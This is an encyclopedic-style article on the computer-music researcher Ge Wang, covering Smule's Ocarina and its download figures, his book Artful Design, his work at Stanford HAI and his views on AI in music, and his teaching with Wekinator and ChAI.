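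A program could probably have predicted much of the score that human judges gave a performance. The researchers measured how far each of 15,000 performances of "Auld Lang Syne" strayed in pitch from the average performance, and those that strayed further generally got lower scores. Variation rose slightly among performances that scored 9 or 10, which might mean that judges rewarded some freedom, though the researchers accept that it could be noise. The comments, about three per session, are a better argument for using human judges. The researchers found the community mostly friendly, although they had to censor some of its hundred most common words.

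Smule made other apps that combined games and instruments. Magic Piano (2010), in which players tap out tunes on the screen, won a children's app award in 2011. Ocarina 2 (2012) shows the next three fingerings of a song and waits until the player gets the first one right, so the player controls the tempo and the length of each note. It keeps no score but awards "breath points". Wang estimated that reaching the top achievement, a million points, would require playing 500 songs 200 times each.

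### What the download counts measure

Ocarina sold quickly. Stanford Magazine's *Rock Out with Your iPhone* (2011) reports more than 500,000 downloads in its account of the app's first months. By May 2009, Smule had sold the app to more than 900,000 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Flute phone lets electronic music making go wide scale*. Those sales come to about $890,000 before Apple's share. In 2010, Apple included Ocarina in the first group of apps in its Hall of Fame. By 2013, Wang counted more than ten million users for Ocarina and Ocarina 2 together.

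Wang's CV puts the number of users for Smule as a whole at 125 million by the time he left in 2013. His *Bio*, from about 2018, puts it at more than 200 million. The growth after he left is mostly other people's work.

All these figures count anyone who ever opened an app, however briefly they played. According to Wang's web page *Ocarina*, the app's ten million users have blown two billion breaths and listened to one another 47 million times, an average of 200 breaths and fewer than five listens each. "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" has 42 notes, so at one breath per note, 200 breaths are enough to play it almost five times. A few enthusiasts must account for much of the total, so the typical user has probably played less, and far fewer people kept playing Ocarina than tried it.

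Ocarina users wrote more than 5,000 scores for the app and posted thousands of videos. One woman played it with her nose, and a man busked with it in the snow. An American soldier in Iraq wrote in a review that the globe was "the most calming art I have ever been introduced to." Wang closed his 2014 article with that review, so it is hardly typical, but it describes the experience he hoped to create.

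Other reviewers were less impressed. In Elated's *Ocarina*, a blogger found the app "quite tricky to start with", despite its reputation as easy. The blogger needed a couple of hours to manage some scales and "Amazing Grace", but found this "immensely satisfying". Later, an App Store user was harsher, writing that updates were rare and calling Ocarina "a forgotten and dead app."

Wang's reasons for the design address the first complaint better than the second. He wanted an instrument small enough to learn and expressive enough to be worth learning, and Ocarina 2 made the start easier with a songbook that let players go at their own pace. But he also admitted that his team had made Ocarina in six weeks, whereas makers refine traditional instruments over decades or centuries, and that much of its popularity might have come from the novelty of playing a phone like a flute, which wears off. Unlike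 a clay ocarina, an app also needs someone to keep it up to date.

### A comic book about design

Wang turned these experiences into a general argument in *Artful Design: Technology in Search of the Sublime*, which Stanford University Press published in September 2018. He won a Guggenheim Fellowship for the project in 2016, and a Stanford fund for the humanities and technology supported it the following year. The book is a 488-page full-colour comic made largely from photographs, and it won a silver medal for graphic novels at the 2019 Independent Publisher Book Awards. The comic form suits the subject because a design depends on how hands, screens and sounds fit together, and a comic can put a picture of the hands next to the explanation. One passage analyses the THX sound logo, the swelling chord that cinemas play before films, and includes ChucK code that recreates it.

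Wang's central argument is that design should serve both practical needs and ends that people value in themselves. A guitar tuner is useful because it helps someone play in tune, but most people play for its own sake. A designer who thinks only about needs will try to get the user to a result with as little effort as possible, which suits the tuner but not the guitar. The guitarist who asked the young Wang about the point of automatic composition had made much the same objection.

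The book states its ideas as numbered principles, several of which appear in Artful Design's *Teach*, a collection of free material for teachers. Smule's apps make good examples of them:

- "Design is an act of alignment." Wang matched an instrument to the parts that an iPhone already had, and added no hardware.
- "Interaction is a loop." An Ocarina player blows, hears the note swell, sees ripples cross the screen and adjusts the next breath. Related drawings picture the user that different interfaces assume. A piano responds to fingers and feet, a flute to fingers and breath, and most phone apps to a fingertip.
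- "Design for human connection." Wang allowed Ocarina exactly one social feature, and spent it on letting strangers hear each other.
- "What we make, makes us." People who had never called themselves musicians filmed themselves playing Ocarina and became, at least for a while, performers.

The last principle applies to engineers too. Wang's ideal is the "pi-shaped person", a play on the common term "T-shaped", which describes someone with broad general knowledge and one deep skill. The Greek letter π has a second leg. According to Wang's CV, engineers should learn both to build things well and to think critically about the history, society and culture their work will enter. With Ocarina, the first kind of training helps an engineer compress a performance to 300 bytes a second, and the second helps the engineer consider whether strangers should see where the player lives.

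"The sublime" is harder to define. Philosophers have long used the term for awe at something too vast or powerful to take in, such as a storm or a mountain range. Wang seems to keep some of that meaning, since the book's website lists a video called "in search of the sublime on the John Muir Trail", a hiking route in California's mountains. A phone app works on a smaller scale, and his best description of the feeling there may be in the 2014 article, where he writes of moments when Ocarina's users forget the technology and feel connected to people on the other side of the world. On this reading, technology approaches the sublime when users stop noticing it and sense something larger. This is an appealing goal but a poor test, because nobody can measure the feeling and two users of the same app may disagree about whether they felt it.

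### Points, tokens and playing alone

If making music is worthwhile in itself, it is unclear why Smule's users should need tokens, ranks and breath points to do it. Wang wrote in 2014 that game elements might "benignly" trick users into being expressive. In *Game Design for Expressive Mobile Music* (2016), he looked for ways to combine goals and rules with open-ended play. He argues that people find a game less intimidating than an instrument, so the game gets them started and the music can then keep them playing. This is plausible, and many piano teachers use stickers in a similar way. But the usage figures offer only weak support, since most people who tried Leaf Trombone never submitted a performance. People may also keep pursuing rewards after they no longer need the encouragement, and someone blowing into a phone to collect a million points may no longer be doing it for the music.

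Ocarina's globe falls short on the principle of human connection if judged by Trueman's standard for a laptop orchestra, that people should play together. The player and the listener are each alone, and neither can answer the other. Smule's later singing apps let two people record a duet, but at different times, so they still don't perform together. Wang could fairly reply that most users would otherwise have made no music at all, and that the soldier in Iraq could not have joined an orchestra. That reply is weaker for anyone who stays home with the app when they could have gone out to play with friends, and Smule's published counts don't separate these users from those who would otherwise have made no music. *Blowin' in the Phone* (2018), a radio feature on Ocarina by The World, described Wang as keen for more people to play music but "a little nervous" about what technology does to their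 lives.

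## Stanford HAI, views on AI and current teaching

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) funds AI research, runs courses and briefs policymakers. Its stated mission is to improve the human condition. It opened in March 2019 with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li as a founding director. Another computer scientist, James Landay, directs it now.

Wang took part in HAI from its first year. In October 2019 HAI published his essay on keeping people involved in automated systems. On 29 October he gave a keynote with the artist Stephanie Dinkins at HAI's conference on AI ethics, policy and governance. Artful Design lists the keynote as "What Do We (Really) Want from AI?", a title Wang has reused with small changes ever since.

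On 7 November 2023, Stanford HAI (2023) announced that Wang would serve as an associate director for three years, alongside the law professor Julian Nyarko and the political scientist Amy Zegart. Associate directors help set the institute's strategy, lead events and advise journalists and policymakers. In late November 2026, just over three years after the announcement, Stanford HAI's *People of HAI* still listed Wang as an associate director and senior fellow, with no mention of a renewal. The page also lists Zegart, but not Nyarko, as a faculty associate director, so HAI has probably revised the list since 2023 and kept Wang on it.

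A month before the appointment, Wang and Vanessa Parli, a manager at HAI, had started *Offscript*, a cross between a podcast and a seminar with a live audience. Landay and the historian Jessica Riskin joined them in November 2023 to discuss AI research. The guests on the fifth episode, in September 2024, were Christopher Manning, who works on language and machine learning, and Mark Algee-Hewitt, a professor of English. The introduction to the series, in Stanford HAI's *HAI Vodcast with Ge Wang and Vanessa Parli* (2023), warns that people at Stanford live in a bubble and tend to mistake human problems for a lack of technology. It defines intelligence as having the means to get what you want, and wisdom as the ability to judge both what you want and how you get it.

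### Four premises

Wang has never set out his view of AI as a formal argument, but his essays and interviews from 2019 to 2026 rest on four premises:

1. People need not automate everything they can.
2. Making something can be worthwhile apart from the result.
3. Tools for such activities should therefore extend a person's effort and not replace it.
4. Institutions that develop AI should question their own aims.

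In Stanford HAI's *Humans in the Loop* (2019), Wang calls a fully automatic system a "Big Red Button". The user presses it and gets an answer without seeing how the system reached it. A user who dislikes the answer has to start again with different input or rebuild the system, and usually can't ask for a little more of one thing and less of another. Wang's example is neural style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the manner of a painting. He shows a holiday snapshot of a happy couple in the style of Edvard Munch's *The Scream*. The software copied Munch's colours and swirls but not the dread, and the couple seem untroubled by the river of lava behind them.

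Wang is open to some automation. In Stanford Engineering's podcast interview *The future of computer music*, he said he might happily snap his fingers and have AI widen access to food, housing, sanitation and education, or help fight climate change. He would hesitate over creative work and education itself. He seems to distinguish between using AI to get people into a classroom and using it to do their learning for them. His preference can also vary within a single activity. Sometimes he would like the kitchen to make him a sandwich, and at other times he wants to cook and make a mess.

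The second premise became more pressing once machines could write songs. In 2019 Wang thought it might be a while before anyone had to decide where a robot songwriter belonged. By January 2025, Suno, a company whose service turns typed descriptions into finished songs, had a large following and had raised $125 million in a funding round. Its chief executive said that most people don't enjoy most of the time they spend making music. In *GenAI Art Is the Least Imaginative Use of AI Imaginable*, Wang (2025) agreed that this was partly true. Musicians spend far longer in practice rooms than on stage, and hikers put up with blisters and mosquitoes. But they choose to do it, and the difficulty is often part of what makes it fulfilling. Wang compared Suno to a company that tells mountaineers climbing is unpleasant and then sells them helicopter tickets.

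The essay gives two reasons to value process. The first is that effort is its own reward, which won't persuade anyone who only wants a song. The second is that the work changes the result. Nick Shaheed, a doctoral student at CCRMA, describes starting a piece from the barest idea and finding out what it is by trying things and adjusting them. Wang similarly said in his 2023 interview with Stanford HAI that writers discover what they mean while they write. If so, someone who skips the work ends up with a different and possibly worse piece, which should matter even to a person who doesn't enjoy practising.

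### Keeping a person in the loop

Wang's alternative is to ask where a person's judgment would improve a system, and then build in a way to use it. A student in one of his courses proposed a tool that rewrites legal documents in plain language, with a slider for the amount of jargon. The slider runs from the original text to a chatty version. A reader can move it back and forth to learn what the legal terms mean, which a one-button translator would not allow.

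Wang's strongest technical example is the doctoral work of Nick Bryan, a former student, on separating a finished recording into voice, drums and other parts. Bryan's program displays the sound as a picture of frequency over time. The user paints roughly where the voice is loudest, listens to the result, and paints again where the separation is wrong. Wang reports that this method outperformed the fully automatic ones of its day. But Bryan finished in 2014, and automatic separation has improved greatly since then, so the example is no longer good evidence that a person makes the result better.

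Wang goes further in the 2019 essay, suggesting that a system with a person in it can do no worse than an automatic one, because the person can always defer to the machine. That holds only if people know when to defer. Suppose a system gets 90 out of 100 answers right, and its user changes ten answers, seven of which were right. Even if the user corrects the other three, the total falls to 86. This matters less in music, where there is often no correct answer apart from what the player wants to hear, so Wang's argument is stronger there than for tasks such as reading medical scans.

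The fourth premise concerns HAI itself. In the 2023 interview, Wang described it as an institute with hundreds of millions of dollars behind it, whose corporate and academic interests were growing closer "for better or for worse". He wanted it to question the assumptions that engineers should automate whatever they can and that efficiency is the highest goal. He also doubted that anyone knew what "human-centered" meant, and preferred "humanistic" because he was not sure that humans deserved to be at the centre of a planet they share with other forms of life. He even asked whether the institute should exist in its current form, which is unusual for a new associate director. HAI's leaders faced such questions in public in the *Offscript* talk series, but it didn't oblige anyone to act on the answers.

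### Objections

A service like Suno can quickly make a song for the many people who have a lyric in mind but no training, or whose hands can't manage a guitar. Wang says little that directly answers this point. In the 2025 essay he mentions "democratize music-making" only as an example of a "bullshit" answer to the guitarist's question about the point of automatic composition. Elsewhere in the essay he argues that such companies turn people into consumers while claiming to make them artists. That may be right, but he offers no evidence about what Suno's users go on to do.

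The reply is also awkward for Wang because he became known for designing Ocarina, an easy instrument sold to people who had never played one. He could answer that an Ocarina player still blows every note, but someone who writes their own lyrics, rejects thirty versions of a song and reworks the next has also put in effort. Wang accepts that prompt writing will become a skill, and asks which other skills will decline in the meantime.

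Other users want only the result, such as a couple who need two minutes of background music for a wedding slideshow. Wang accepts this use more readily than his essay's title suggests. He writes that he is not opposed in principle to generative AI, even for art, and that "there should be room for that, too", provided there is also room for people who want to do things the hard way.

He worries that the first kind of music will crowd out the second. In the podcast he objected that companies train their models on artists' work without consent or payment. He feared even more that generic music would replace those artists and that the public would accept it because it made somebody money. His impression was that engineers were the people most enthusiastic about generative art, and he said most artists he knew had never asked for it.

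Wang's earlier essay contains a good counterargument, where he pointed out in 2019 that radio, records and streaming had not stopped people from singing and playing for themselves. Song generators probably won't stop amateurs either. Professionals are in more danger, because an advertising agency that generates a jingle no longer pays a composer to write one, however much the composer enjoys the work. The argument from the joy of making music is therefore little help to professionals, who need the argument about consent and payment, which Wang endorses but has developed much less.

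It is also hard to say which difficulties are worth keeping. In *Counterpoints*, a Stanford Daily column, Feng (2026) reports Wang's recent phrase "virtuous labor" and his view that a good tool demands time, practice and patience. In the same column, Tom Liu, a student pianist, hopes that AI can remove inefficiencies from learning the piano so that players can concentrate on the human side. Wang has removed plenty of labour himself. ChucK spares composers from scheduling samples, and Ocarina plays every note in tune. His only general guidance is that each situation has its own balance for the designer to discover. This is sensible, but two thoughtful designers could follow his principles and still disagree about what to automate.

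Other researchers have moved in the same direction. *Emerging AI Technologies for Music*, an introduction to a special issue connected with a 2026 workshop, describes a growing consensus that fully autonomous generation has limits and that musicians need tools they can control. Its editors organised the workshop on that theme, so they are not neutral. In November 2026, Georgia Tech's *Finding the Right Note* reported that the music technologist Gil Weinberg was asking what a musician does when anyone can get an R&B song about grapes by typing a prompt.

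### Music and AI

Wang was on leave in 2024–25. Colleagues covered three of his courses, and Stanford did not offer the fourth, Music and AI. He wrote the Suno essay that year and spoke at the MIT Media Lab in May. According to Wang's *Teaching*, he returned to a full load in 2025–26: The Art of Design in the fall, Music and AI plus a course on compositional algorithms and psychoacoustics (how people perceive sound) in the winter, and the Stanford Laptop Orchestra in the spring.

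The course Music and AI first ran in winter 2023, with support from HAI, and counts as both music and computer science. In the 2023 interview, Wang said he wanted students to play with AI and think about it as broadly as possible. He found that this also eased what he calls AI FOMO, or fear of missing out, which most of his students felt. Some musicians wondered whether they should have studied deep learning, even though it had never interested them, while computer scientists feared that their research would be obsolete before they finished it.

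The *Music and AI* syllabus (Wang, 2024) ranks asking good questions about AI in music as its first aim, designing software second and mastering particular tools third. Students build one system that classifies music by genre or mood and another that generates it, so they learn how the technology works before they judge it. They also write short responses to questions such as whether a given music generator is "even a good idea". One assignment let them use ChatGPT for this as long as the viewpoint was their own, which is generous but hard to reconcile with Wang's belief that people find their viewpoint by writing.

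Wang asks students to make useless things that interest them. One student, Matt, built auto-rizz.ck, a program that detects seductive glances and plays cheesy saxophone music in response. Matt wrote afterwards that it had been a relief to make something that wasn't "for" anything.

### Teaching a joystick to sing

For an assignment called "Wekinate Your World", students build three small interactive systems, including at least one expressive instrument, and try them out on roommates or friends. They use Wekinator, a program by Rebecca Fiebrink, who was a graduate student with Wang at Princeton. Wekinator learns to map an input, such as a hand movement, to an output, such as a sound. Wang (2024) explains in *Programming Etude #3* that the user alternates between training it with examples and running it on new input.

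A simple case shows how this works. Suppose a player wants a joystick to control pitch. They hold it at one end, position 0, and record the note they want there, 220 hertz, which is the A below middle C. They move it to the other end, position 1, and record 440 hertz, an octave higher. Then they train the model. If it draws a straight line between the two examples, its rule is

`pitch = 220 + 220 × position`

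and the player hears 330 hertz at the halfway point. Nobody chose that note. The model filled it in.

The player would prefer middle C there, about 262 hertz, so they record a third example, position 0.5 with 262 hertz, and retrain. A model that can only draw straight lines now has a problem, because no straight line passes through all three points. The best compromise, by the usual method of least squares, gives about 197, 307 and 417 hertz at the three positions and misses every example. A model that can bend does better. One curve that fits all three exactly is

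`pitch = 220 − 52 × position + 272 × position²`

The new example also changes notes the player didn't specify. At position 0.25 the pitch drops from 275 hertz to 224, and at 0.75 from 385 to 334. The lower half of the joystick's range now covers only a few notes, which allows fine control, while the upper half covers many. The player adds more examples until they like the result. Wekinator usually uses a small neural network, which would produce a somewhat different curve, but the player corrects it in the same way.

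A programmer could have written either formula by hand. Training by example helps more when a game controller with several sticks has to control ten properties of a simulated violin at once. Few people could write the equations for that, but a player can hold the controller in a way that feels right and pick the sound that should go with it. Fiebrink argues in *Interactive Machine Learning for Music* that examples convey this kind of bodily knowledge to a computer better than mathematics and code do. Wang's third premise also has a precise meaning in Wekinator, where the machine does the interpolation, which no musician would miss, and the player keeps listening and choosing.

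### Small models inside ChucK

Wekinator began partly as experiments in ChucK, and since 2023 it has been available inside the language as part of ChAI, short for "ChucK for AI". Wang and Yikai Li lead the project, according to ChucK's *ChAI*. ChAI's other tools are mostly decades old. They include a basic neural network, a nearest-neighbour search that finds the stored sounds most similar to a new one, and a hidden Markov model, which learns how likely one event is to follow another and can then produce new rhythms or melodies. Other functions measure properties of a sound, such as loudness and brightness, to give the tools numerical input.

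Li and Wang (2024) say in *ChAI => Interactive AI Tools in ChucK* that these methods are not state of the art. They chose the methods because a small model can learn from a handful of examples in seconds or less, so a performer can retrain it on stage. In Celeste Betancur's *Pandora's Dream*, the performer writes code live while models learn from the incoming sound. At a Stanford concert in June 2023, Betancur used the system to control 12 laptops and 124 audience phones. Another project lets guitarists use their faces instead of pedals. Opening and closing the mouth produces a wah-wah effect, and turning the head bends the pitch.

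Li and Wang present ChAI as an alternative to generative AI, although a hidden Markov model that writes melodies is also generative. ChAI differs in that the musician supplies the examples, can hear at once what the model has learned and can change it. Their evidence that this works is projects and students' reflections, with no comparison group. One student, who specialised in machine learning, concluded that AI was "astoundingly competent" but humans were astounding, and that AI was a long way from matching what the class had made. It is now doubtful that AI is still so far behind, because it has improved so much since that class in early 2023. The student also thought that AI might never need to match the class's work, a view that does not depend on how good the models become.

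On 6 June 2026, before SLOrk's spring concert, Wang gave a talk called "Music and AI: What Do We (Really) Want?" In the invitation, *this Saturday (6/6): Stanford Laptop Orchestra @ Bing Concert Hall*, Wang (2026) wrote that the orchestra had created the concert without AI tools, although some pieces would comment on technology. He presumably meant tools that help to compose or write code, since Alex Han's network of programs for *Deep Space Nine* makes its own musical decisions. By then, Wang had been asking the question in the talk's title for almost seven years. In the Suno essay, he admitted that he still had no satisfying answer to the guitarist's version of it, and said he now teaches his students to ask it about everything they build.
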